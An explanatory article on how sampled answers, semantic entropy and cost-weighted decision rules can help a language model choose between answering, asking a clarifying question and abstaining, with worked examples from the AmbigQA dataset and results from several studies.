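# Using several sampled answers to decide whether a language model should answer, ask for clarification or abstain

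## Sampled answers and the three possible replies

Given a question, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) assigns high probability to some continuations and very low probability to most. Software can sample more than one answer from those probabilities, so researchers can ask a model the same question ten times and see how the answers vary. Several groups now use that variation to decide whether the system should answer, clarify (ask the user what they meant) or abstain (decline because the model does not have the answer).

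### How a model produces an answer

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

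Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question leads to the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, greedy decoding maximizes the probability of the next token and not of the whole text. The greedy answer is therefore not always the model's most likely answer, although people often describe it that way. Suppose a model starts its answer with "The" at probability 0.6 and with "Merry" at 0.4. After "The", no continuation has a probability above 0.3, while after "Merry", "Clayton" has a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding picks "The" and ends with a text of probability 0.18 at best (0.6 × 0.3), although "Merry Clayton" had a probability of 0.38 (0.4 × 0.95).

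Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. They stay the same at T = 1 and flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Changing the temperature does not change the model. Many systems also cut off the least probable tokens, because even a 3% chance of an implausible token at each step makes at least one almost certain in a text of 500 tokens.

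These settings affect how to interpret experimental results. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.5. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, also drew ten, but used what they call unbiased samples, which follow the model's own probabilities. The same model would tend to give more consistent answers to the same question in the first experiment than in the second, so eight matching answers out of ten are weaker evidence of confidence in the first.

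A sample set is the K answers that the software draws independently from a model for one input. Baan and colleagues call it a "belief state". A greedy answer of "Merry Clayton" looks the same whether its probability was 0.95 or only slightly higher than a rival's, whereas ten samples will usually include a close rival. However, ten samples will miss an answer with a probability of 0.1 about 35% of the time.

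### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Counting how often the samples agree requires deciding which answers count as the same. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model, asked for the capital of France, produces "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If these count as three different answers, their entropy (a standard measure of spread) is 0.94. Merging the two that name Paris lowers it to 0.33, which is a much fairer picture of a model that mostly gives one answer. Kuhn and colleagues call this second quantity semantic entropy, and it is zero when all the samples mean the same thing.

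Kuhn and colleagues merge two answers if each implies the other, given the question. The comparison has to include the question because "Paris" is not a complete claim on its own. A small model trained to recognise implication compares the answers. They checked it against 300 answers labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

Later work shows that grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), one question asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The grouping step separated them, so the score indicated uncertainty where there was probably none. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*,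 think that the comparison step is the main weakness of the approach. Implication models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs like "It is Paris." and a longer sentence with the same content. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers, made the opposite error. They scored contradictory pairs at 0.91 because the sentences shared a topic and most of their words. When Hoche and colleagues used an encoder that they had trained for this one task instead, existing uncertainty measures improved in 120 of 126 comparisons.

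Cole and colleagues, by contrast, compared strings after lowercasing them and removing punctuation, and found that more sophisticated matching barely helped. Answer length probably explains much of the difference, since a full sentence can be paraphrased in many more ways than a two-word name.

### When each reply is right

The question "Who was the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" is ambiguous because it has at least two reasonable readings with different correct answers. Merry Clayton sang the female part on the Rolling Stones' 1969 recording, and Lisa Fischer sang it on tour from 1989 to 2015.

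Suppose that six of ten samples name Clayton and four name Fischer, and that some add "on the album" or "in concert". The system should clarify by asking whether the user means the recording or the live shows. This is a good question because the user can answer it without knowing either name. If the user says "the recording" and ten fresh samples all name Clayton, the system should answer. Now suppose that a weaker model receives the clear question about the recording and names six different singers in ten samples. That system should abstain rather than ask for clarification, because the user has already said everything relevant.

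Baan and colleagues set out four conditions under which clarifying is ideal:

- A direct answer would have been wrong.
- The clarifying question is relevant and the user can answer it.
- The model could not reach the correct answer without the user's reply, for instance by looking something up.
- The model has the facts to answer once the reading is fixed.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If a model has no information about the Stones' touring singers, a clarification that the user meant the tour won't help it answer.

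The choice between clarifying and abstaining depends on whether the model is uncertain about the question or about the facts. Cole and colleagues call these denotational and epistemic uncertainty, and explain them with an idealized system that translates a question into a database query and then runs it. The system has denotational uncertainty when it is unsure which query the user intended, and epistemic uncertainty when the query is clear but the database lacks the entry.

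Many other papers, including that of Baan and colleagues, use "aleatoric" for uncertainty about the question, but the word fits badly. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that no amount of training data can remove, as in tomorrow's temperature. More training data will not reveal what a particular user meant either, but the user can clear that up with one short reply. "Epistemic" is less of a problem. The survey's example is a model that gave 6 as the seventh decimal of the square root of 2, where the correct digit is 5 and more training could fix the error.

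Language models do not normally build an explicit query, so both kinds of uncertainty affect the same ten answers. A model could give six Claytons and four Fischers because it reliably produces both facts but varies in which reading it follows. It could also do so because it always follows the "recording" reading and guesses between two names that its training data linked to the song. If the answers are bare names, the two cases look the same, although the model should ask for clarification in the first and abstain in the second.

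A different problem arises when a model knows only the fact about the recording. It will name Clayton ten times out of ten, so the samples don't reveal that the question has a second reading. Researchers disagree about the right reply. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's model-realizable answers, which are the correct answers it can reliably produce once the matching reading is spelled out. The model should abstain if it has none, answer if it has one, and clarify if it has several. By that rule, the Clayton-only model should answer. Anyone who treats ambiguity as a property of the question would want it to clarify, as would a user who meant the tour. The same behaviour can therefore count as correct in one study and as a mistake in another.

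### AmbigQA

Most experiments on this choice use one dataset. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, took 14,042 questions that real people had typed into Google search. Paid annotators searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. Where they found more than one, they wrote a minimally edited version of the question for each answer, so that "Gimme Shelter" has one version about the recording and another about the tour. (Strictly, AmbigQA is the name of the task and AmbigNQ that of the data, but later papers use the first name for both.)

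Questions with several answers make up 47% of the training portion (10,036 questions), 51% of the development portion (2,002) and 56% of the test portion (2,004). Min and colleagues suspect that the training figure is lower because only one annotator worked on each training question and missed some readings. Later studies filter the data differently. Baan and colleagues used the development portion because the test portion is not public. They removed 170 questions because annotators had disagreed about whether they were ambiguous. That left 1,832 questions, 58.5% of them ambiguous, with about three readings each. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used 575 ambiguous questions and 2,460 clarified versions, about 4.3 per question.

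Few of these questions look ambiguous until someone looks for the answer. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two possible answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. Another is about the career sacks of Clay Matthews, which is the name of two American football players. In a sample of 100 questions, unclear references to events were the most common source of ambiguity (39%), followed by unclear properties (27%) and unclear people or things (23%). When Min and colleagues trained a classifier to detect ambiguity from the question alone, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label.

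Baan and colleagues give several reasons for using AmbigQA besides its wide use. Many of the alternatives derive from it or from the same collection of Google questions, so they would add little independent evidence. A model answering from memory faces both kinds of uncertainty on AmbigQA, which is necessary for testing both clarifying and abstaining. The annotated readings can also serve as hidden intents for a simulated user, a second language model that answers the clarifying questions.

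These are good reasons, but agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies share their questions and any annotation errors. The readings are also reconstructions, since nobody asked the people who typed the questions what they had wanted to know.

### Four measures

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. When a system may abstain, researchers usually compute accuracy only over the questions it answers. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers.

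Accuracy and coverage need to be read together. Suppose a model answers 80% of 60 easy questions and 25% of 40 hard ones correctly. If it answers everything, it gives 48 + 10 = 58 correct answers, an accuracy of 58%. If it declines all the hard questions, accuracy on the rest rises to 80% and coverage drops to 60%. The user then gets 48 correct answers instead of 58, but only 12 wrong ones instead of 42. Declining 40 questions at random would have left accuracy at about 58%, so the gain comes from declining the hard ones. Baan and colleagues leave declined questions out of their accuracy figures, so a system can score high in their experiments while declining many questions. Cole and colleagues instead set a minimum accuracy of 80% and report the largest share of questions a system can answer at that level, starting with those where its confidence is highest.

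AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. If the score is a confidence value, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Tang and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well a score separates questions that are ambiguous for a given model from those that are not, so their figures are not comparable with those of Farquhar and colleagues.

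Balanced accuracy suits the three-way choice. It measures the share of correct decisions separately for questions that call for an answer, clarification or abstention, then averages the three shares. If 60 questions in 100 call for an answer, 25 for clarification and 15 for abstention, a system that always answers makes the right choice 60% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, however, is only 33%, the average of 100%, 0% and 0%.

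## What a set of samples can and cannot tell the model in theory

### The distribution as a picture of belief

A system that acts on ten sampled answers has to treat the spread among them as a sign of uncertainty. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, justify this by starting from an agent that does not know which state the world is in, so it lists the states it considers possible and ranks them by plausibility. For a model that answers questions, each possible state is a different answer, and the answers are ranked by the probabilities the model assigns to them.

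Objectivists interpret such a probability as a frequency, so a probability of 0.4 for "Lisa Fischer" would mean that about 40% of comparable speakers would give that name. Subjectivists interpret it as one agent's degree of belief. According to the 2023 paper, most text generators do not meet the formal conditions for the frequency interpretation. The 0.4 then describes the model, not the share of people who would name Fischer or the chance that Fischer is the correct answer.

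In their 2026 work on clarifying and abstaining, Baan and colleagues take the same view but specify that the distribution represents the model's uncertainty under a given sampling algorithm, so it depends on the temperature and cut-offs used. They also keep the full text of the samples instead of reducing it to a score, because the text may contain a hedge, a refusal or a remark about the question's ambiguity.

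### Why the picture may mislead

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that semantic entropy and most alternatives to it are just unsupervised clustering. A clustering algorithm groups items by similarity, without labels that give the correct grouping. It can show that the items in a group are similar, but not that the group corresponds to anything real. In the same way, ten matching answers show that a model is consistent, but not whether it is correct.

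This description fits semantic entropy, but it fits P(true), another method on their list, less well. The P(true) score is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether one of its own answers is true, so it involves no groups of answers. Chen and colleagues point out that the model's internal states form separate regions for high and low scores, but that is probably true of any score that depends on those states.

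They also object that the scores depend on settings that nobody can justify independently. At a temperature near zero, all the samples are the same, so no comparison between them can do better than chance. The wording of the prompt matters too. When Baan and colleagues asked for short answers in their 2026 experiments, answers became up to ten times shorter on average with little loss of accuracy, but they often lost the phrases that show which interpretation of the question the model had followed.

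Chen and colleagues argue that engineers should adjust a system's caution through the threshold at which it declines to answer, rather than through the temperature. If the score changes with the temperature, a low score could reflect either the model's knowledge or the way the software samples tokens.

Post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, also changes the distribution. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how often ten samples all had the same meaning. With assistant models, this happened for 40% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. In an experiment that compared training stages, the share was 0.0% before post-training, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after training on preferences between pairs of answers. In another model family, Tulu-3, it was 0.5% after post-training.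 The size of the effect depends on the training recipe, so a threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

Different scores also rank different questions as the most uncertain. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on a set of science questions, Chen and colleagues listed the 10% of questions that each of several scores ranked as most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and P(true) had a Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by all items on either list) of 0.080. That means about 15% of the questions on one list were also on the other, compared with 10% for two random lists. At least one of the two rankings must be poor, but the comparison doesn't show which.

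### Errors on which all samples agree

If ten sampled answers all have the same meaning, their semantic entropy is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, found that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Among questions where all the samples agree, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 50% because every question gets the same score.

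Ma and colleagues tried to recover some information from the model's logits, the raw scores that are converted into token probabilities. The conversion preserves the differences between the scores but discards their overall level, which may partly reflect how much relevant training data the model has seen. On questions where all the sampled answers agreed, their measure reached an AUROC of 58.9% to 66.7% across two models and two datasets. This is better than chance, but too weak for deciding which unanimous answers to trust. The measure also requires access to the logits, which are not available from the sampled text alone.

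One defence of semantic entropy is that it measures belief, so it should show high confidence when a model is confident in a false answer. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction between belief and truth in theory but think that a measure of belief is of little use as a safeguard. They add that researchers already judge these methods by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, and so expect them to track truth. Nor do good average results convince them, because an average can look good when most of a model's errors are ones where its sampled answers vary.

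Baan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that samples reflect probability under a model and not reality. They had already written in 2023 that it was "not obvious" that the model's probability distribution should indicate errors, since it doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the model's design and parameters are right.

The objection matters more for choosing between answering and abstaining than for deciding whether to ask for clarification. Whether to answer or abstain depends on whether the answer is true, and agreement among samples is only a proxy for that. Whether to ask for clarification depends on what the user might have meant, which can't be looked up in a reference work. A model that has learned from a great deal of human writing has some evidence about this, although it may still put far too much weight on the most common reading.

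Chen and colleagues also point out that there is no reference value for how uncertain a model should have been. A real question usually has one recorded outcome, and one outcome does not reveal a probability. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using small invented worlds with known rules. In one, a memo describes a company but omits some of the factors that determine whether it will default, and the exact chance of default can be calculated from the rules (12.3% in one example). Dai and colleagues compared these exact values with the probabilities that 16 models reported. This method makes it possible in principle to check a model's uncertainty, but the worlds are artificial and the test covers reported probabilities, not samples.

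### Whether a model can describe its own distribution

If a model could list its plausible answers and their weights when asked, sampling would be unnecessary. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* by measuring whether a summary such as "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille" carries the same information as 50 sampled answers. They drew further answers from the model, hid one word at a time and had a second model predict the missing word, once with the summary in view and once with the 50 samples. The score measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are, so lower is better. In a check on known cases, a complete summary scored better than a slightly incomplete one 94.2% of the time.

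The researchers compared four kinds of output, each produced by the same model that had generated the samples. The scores below are in thousandths.

| Model | Single greedy answer | Asked to list all possibilities | Asked to reason, then list | Summary of ten real samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

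Asking these models for all the possibilities gave a less faithful picture than a single greedy answer that mentioned no alternatives. Models trained to reason did no better. QwQ 32B scored 96 with a greedy answer, 105 when it reasoned and listed the possibilities, and 91 when it summarised ten samples, where lower is better.

Part of the reason is that the models add uncertainty that isn't in the samples. With Qwen2.5 72B, the reasoned summary offered several answers on 36% of the questions even though the samples all agreed. Greedy answers instead leave out uncertainty, as they gave one option on the 46% of questions where the samples varied.

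Because the score rewards resemblance to samples, a method that sees samples has an advantage. The test is meant to measure whether a model can do without them, so this is not really a flaw. The score's units are hard to interpret, but Kirchhof and colleagues give a useful comparison. People who summarised Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored 90, and the model itself scored 88 on the same questions. Summaries of real samples also contained the true answer more often than greedy answers did (76.0% against 71.3%), and slightly more often than the much longer reasoned summaries (74.1%).

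This is a good argument for giving a model its samples before it chooses a reply. However, the sampled answers often don't vary. The smallest Qwen2.5 model always gave the same answer on 7% of questions, the largest on 50%, and Gemma 3 27B on 71%.

### The mixture formula

When the samples do vary, the variation can come from the question or from the facts. A short formula separates them. Let q be the question, d one of its readings and a an answer:

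P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q), summed over all readings d

P(d | q) is the probability that the model follows reading d, and P(a | d) is the probability that it gives answer a under that reading. For "Who was the female singer on Gimme Shelter?", suppose the model follows the recording reading with probability 0.6 and then always names Merry Clayton. Otherwise, it follows the tour reading and always names Fischer. The formula then gives Clayton a probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

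The formula describes only the model's behaviour, so the model need not first pick a reading and then look up a fact. The formula also assumes that once the reading is fixed, the wording of the question doesn't affect the answer. But a model might answer differently when the user spells out "Gimme Shelter on tour" than when it interprets the original question that way without saying so.

Uncertainty about the question is a spread in P(d | q), and uncertainty about the facts is a spread in P(a | d). Ten sampled answers that each give only a name are evidence only about P(a | q), the left-hand side of the equation. Many different combinations of the two distributions on the right-hand side produce the same P(a | q).

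### Computing semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures the spread on the left-hand side. To compute it, the software estimates a probability p for each group of answers with the same meaning. Ma and colleagues describe a version that adds up the model's own probabilities for the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. If only the text is available, the share of samples in each group can serve instead. The entropy is then

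H = −Σ p × ln p, summed over the groups

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten matching answers have an entropy of −1 × ln 1 = 0. A 9/1 split gives 0.325, a 6/4 split gives 0.673, and a 5/5 split gives 0.693, the maximum for two groups. Ten different answers give 2.303.

### Three sets of ten answers

Suppose we sample a model ten times on the original question about Gimme Shelter and get "Clayton" five times and "Fischer" five times. The model can answer either reading correctly and follows each one half the time. The entropy of its answers is −0.5 × ln 0.5 − 0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. The system should ask for clarification.

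Suppose a weaker model receives the clear question about the recording, guesses between the same two names and also returns five of each. The entropy is again 0.693 nats, but the system should abstain unless a wrong answer does very little harm.

A third model receives the original question and always answers as if it were about the recording. All ten samples name Clayton, so the entropy is zero. The model might name Fischer if the user mentioned the tour, but the samples cannot show whether it would.

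No threshold on semantic entropy can handle all three cases. The known readings and the guesses have the same score but need different replies, and the hidden reading has the same score as a clear question with a known answer.

### Splitting the entropy in two

Entropy obeys an identity that separates the first two sets, provided that the readings are known:

total entropy = information shared between readings and answers + entropy left within readings

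The last term is the entropy of the answers under each reading, averaged with weights P(d | q). It is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after the user named the reading. The shared information, or mutual information, is the amount by which naming the reading reduces the entropy.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in two lines in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*. They add the average entropy within readings to the total and subtract it again, then show that the total minus this average is the shared term. The shared term is never negative because entropy is concave, which means that a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as its parts have on average.

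When the question has two readings and each leads to one certain answer, the entropy left within readings is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. All 0.693 nats are therefore shared information, and a clarifying question would remove all of the uncertainty. When the model is guessing on a clear question, the only reading has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the shared information is 0 and a clarifying question would remove none of the uncertainty.

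Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the model follows each reading half the time, always names Clayton for the recording, and guesses evenly between the two names for the tour. Clayton then has a probability of 0.75 and Fischer 0.25, so the total entropy is 0.562. The entropy left within readings is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347, and the shared information is the remaining 0.216. Asking the user which reading they meant would help, but more than half of the uncertainty would remain.

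The shared information can also be zero when a question is plainly ambiguous. If the model guesses evenly between the same two names under both readings, the user's reply does not change the distribution of answers. The identity also cannot be used to detect a reading to which the model assigns zero probability. If P(d | q) is 1 for the recording and the model always names Clayton, the total and both of its parts are zero.

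The names of the two parts can cause confusion because researchers have applied both to the same term, the shared information. The older version of the identity uses different settings of a model's parameters in place of the readings. The shared information then measures disagreement between versions of the model, and researchers call it epistemic. Walha and colleagues, like Hou and colleagues before them, use clarified versions of the question instead, so the shared information becomes the aleatoric part. In a 2023 paper, Baan and colleagues object to both labels because they merge the source of an uncertainty with whether anyone can reduce it. Variation between human annotators, for example, comes from the data and should count as irreducible, yet better guidelines would reduce it.

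To use the identity, a system needs the readings and their weights, and ten short answers to the original question provide neither. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate the two parts, usually by generating clarified questions and sampling answers to each.

### A rule for choosing among three replies

Entropy measures spread but leaves out what is at stake. A rule for choosing a reply needs three more quantities: the value V of a right answer, the harm L of a wrong one and the cost c of asking the user a question. Let declining be worth 0, and let p be the probability that the best available answer is right for this user. The expected values are:

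- Answer: p × V − (1 − p) × L
- Abstain: 0
- Clarify: −c, plus the value of answering or abstaining (whichever is better) after the user's reply, averaged over the possible replies

Answering is better than abstaining when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than L / (V + L), where V is the value of a right answer and L is the loss from a wrong one. If V is 1 and L is 2, the threshold is two thirds. Suppose that asking a clarifying question has a penalty of 0.2, because it takes the user's time, and that the system estimates every probability from the model's own distribution.

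| Situation | Answer | Clarify | Abstain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 split, two known readings | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | Clarify |
| 5/5 split, guesses on a clear question | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | Abstain |
| Recording known, tour guessed | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 | Clarify |
| All ten agree, one reading assumed | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | Answer |

When a question has two readings and the model knows the answer to both, asking for clarification ensures a right answer but subtracts 0.2, so it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. When the question is clear and the model is guessing, the user's reply adds nothing, so the system still declines and loses 0.2 for asking. When the model knows the singer on the recording but guesses about the tour, asking lets the system give half of the users a right answer and decline the other half, so it is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

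These choices depend on the penalties. If the penalty for asking for clarification were 0.3 instead of 0.2, answering would be the better choice in the third row. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.5, the threshold would fall to one third and even the 5/5 guess would be worth giving, with an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same ten samples should therefore be handled differently in a trivia game and a medical service.

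The last row shows what happens when the samples miss one reading of the question. Suppose 40% of the people who ask it mean the tour. Answering "Clayton" is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, which is worse than abstaining. Clarifying would be worth 0.8 if the model can name Fischer when someone mentions the tour, and 0.4 if it cannot and declines. The rule picks the worst of the three replies because it uses the p of 1 estimated from the samples instead of the true value, 0.6.

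### Where the rule comes from

Decision theorists had applied this reasoning to software long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and on the costs and benefits, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to acting and to not acting, both when the user wanted help and when the user did not. The expected values of acting and not acting are equal at a threshold probability he called p*. If not acting is worth 0 whether or not the user wants help, p* is the L / (V + L) above.

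A year later, Paek and Horvitz, in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, extended the approach to whole conversations. They drew on an observation from psychology that people weigh the effort of asking for clarification now against the effort of repairing a misunderstanding later. Their software estimated the probability that a conversation had failed at each of four levels: whether the user was addressing the system, whether it had recognized the words, whether it had correctly inferred the goal, and whether both sides were engaged in the same activity. It then took the action with the highest expected value.

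In one prototype, a automated receptionist, a visitor spoke at length and hesitantly about a friend on the third floor, and the speech recogniser garbled the words. The most likely goal, asking for directions, had a probability of only about one half. Because the most likely failure was in recognising the words, the system asked the visitor to repeat them. Another prototype controlled a slide presentation. When the user kept correcting it, the best choice at first was to confirm its most likely guess, but after the third turn it was better to stop and troubleshoot.

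Paek and Horvitz used value-of-information analysis to choose which question to ask. For each possible question, the system finds the best action after each possible reply, averages the values of those actions weighted by how likely each reply is, and compares that average with the value of acting immediately. The clarify line in the rule above is the same calculation for a single question.

The designers of the older systems built explicit probabilistic models of what a user might want, at first by hand, which gave an estimate of P(d | q) for the small set of goals each system covered. A language model handles almost any question but does not provide that estimate separately. When the older systems took no action, it was mainly because the user probably did not want help, whereas a question-answering system abstains because it lacks a fact. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) returns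 to the older design, with an agent that keeps an explicit belief over a set of candidates, updates it after each reply and decides at every turn whether to ask again or commit.

### What K samples miss

Even a perfect rule would have to work with a rough estimate of the distribution. If an answer has probability p, the chance that all K samples miss it is (1 − p)^K, which is 35% for p = 0.1 and K = 10, as noted earlier. The true entropy of a 0.9/0.1 distribution is 0.325 nats, but an estimate from ten samples will be zero about a third of the time.

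For a 95% chance of seeing an answer at least once, the model must be sampled 29 times if the answer has probability 0.1, 59 times if it has probability 0.05, and 299 times if it has probability 0.01. If all the answers other than the most likely one had a combined probability of 26%, ten samples would still all agree about 5% of the time. Ten matching samples are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem, even about the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

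Splits are also noisy. When two answers are equally likely, ten samples split 5/5 only 25% of the time and 7/3 or more unevenly 34% of the time.

With the values used in the table and two readings that the model knows, clarifying is better than answering whenever the less likely reading has a probability above 6.7%, but ten samples miss a reading with that probability half the time. A lower temperature makes such misses more common. If the choice between two answers depends on a single token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the 0.1 to about 0.012, and ten samples then miss the less likely answer 88% of the time. Taking more samples helps only with readings that the model sometimes follows.

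## What models do with ambiguous questions when left alone

Chat models nearly always answer an ambiguous question when they have no sampled answers to compare and no instructions about ambiguity. Researchers found this in models from 2022 and again in models from 2026. It is less clear how often answering is a mistake, since the model often mentions which interpretation it assumed, and some users would rather not be asked to clarify.

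### How often models ask

In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) made 200 trivia questions vague, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?". GPT-3 almost never asked for clarification. Telling it to ask when a question was ambiguous or imprecise raised its accuracy on the vague and original questions together only from 34% to 38%. Accuracy reached 55% when the software first classified each question and then made the model ask about the vague ones.

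*Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten later models on AmbigQA: six from OpenAI, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Su and Cardie gave each model 1,000 questions, some ambiguous and some clear, and had another model label the replies. Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 85.7%. Depending on the model, they asked a clarifying question in 0.2% to 4.9% of these replies and refused in at most 1.7%.

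The labels are not fully consistent, so small differences between these models mean little. For GPT-4.1, the labelling model found answers in 99.5% of replies, clarifying questions in 0.3% and no refusals. At least 99.2% should therefore count as plain answers, but the reported figure is 91.7%. This discrepancy is too small to undermine the main finding, but it is much larger than the gap between models that ask for clarification 0.3% and 0.7% of the time.

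Su and Cardie also repeated the test with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The models asked clarifying questions even less often, although the passages could have alerted them to a second interpretation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%.

Baan and colleagues found much the same with six other models, which ordinarily asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of AmbigQA questions. That is far too few, because more than half of the questions were ambiguous and the models often lacked the facts as well. The same models ask for clarification and abstain much more often after reading their own sampled answers.

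### Recognising ambiguity when asked about it

Models might fail to ask for clarification because they do not notice the ambiguity. To test this, Su and Cardie had each model judge whether the questions were ambiguous instead of answering them. They listed signs of ambiguity in the prompt, such as several possible correct answers, and asked for a verdict, an explanation and a list of readings. The table compares these verdicts with what the same models did when given only the question. All figures are percentages from runs without Wikipedia passages.

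| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked the user: ambiguous questions | Asked the user: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

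GPT-4o labelled 80.3% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked the user to clarify only 0.5% of them. Su and Cardie describe this as knowing without showing. That seems too generous to the models, because GPT-4o also labelled 61.9% of the clear questions as ambiguous. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50% in telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten models, reached 62.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B reached 50.8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

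Some of the questions behind these false alarms may actually be ambiguous. Baan and colleagues point out that AmbigQA labels "What channel is the new show FBI on?" as clear, with the answer CBS, although the channel depends on the country. But missing annotations cannot explain all the false alarms, because GPT-4o also called 65.4% of the clarified versions ambiguous, and annotators had written those specifically to have one reading.

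GPT-3 recognised ambiguity better in the *CLAM* experiments, where it reliably separated the vague trivia questions from the originals when the prompt included five labelled examples. That task is much easier, because "Where in England was she born?" visibly lacks a name. Nothing in the wording of "Who was the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" reveals that a different singer went on tour, and Baan and colleagues suspect that even people would struggle to mark such questions as ambiguous. There is therefore good evidence that, when the wording is visibly incomplete, models can recognise the ambiguity but fail to act on it. For AmbigQA, much of the problem is probably that they cannot recognise it.

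Su and Cardie say models answer ambiguous questions instead of asking for clarification because training rewards answers, which human raters find helpful. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier suggested that the reason is that the training data contain few conversations with clarifying questions. Neither group tested its explanation, although other researchers have since changed the behavior with further training.

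### What the answers reveal

Models also deal with ambiguity in ways that a count of clarifying questions misses. Baan and colleagues read the replies of two small models, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B, to 33 ambiguous AmbigQA questions. More than 94% were direct answers. Depending on the model, 45–54% stated at least part of the interpretation they assumed, for example by starting with "In the US". Another 24–30% gave several answers, and only 15–20% gave no sign that the question could mean anything else.

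These figures are rough, because the set is so small that each reply accounts for three percentage points. They still make the 95% answer rates look less alarming, since all of these replies would count as answers under Su and Cardie's labels. A user who sees "In the US" can tell that the model has misunderstood and try again, and one who gets both singers' names, each with its context, may not need a clarifying question.

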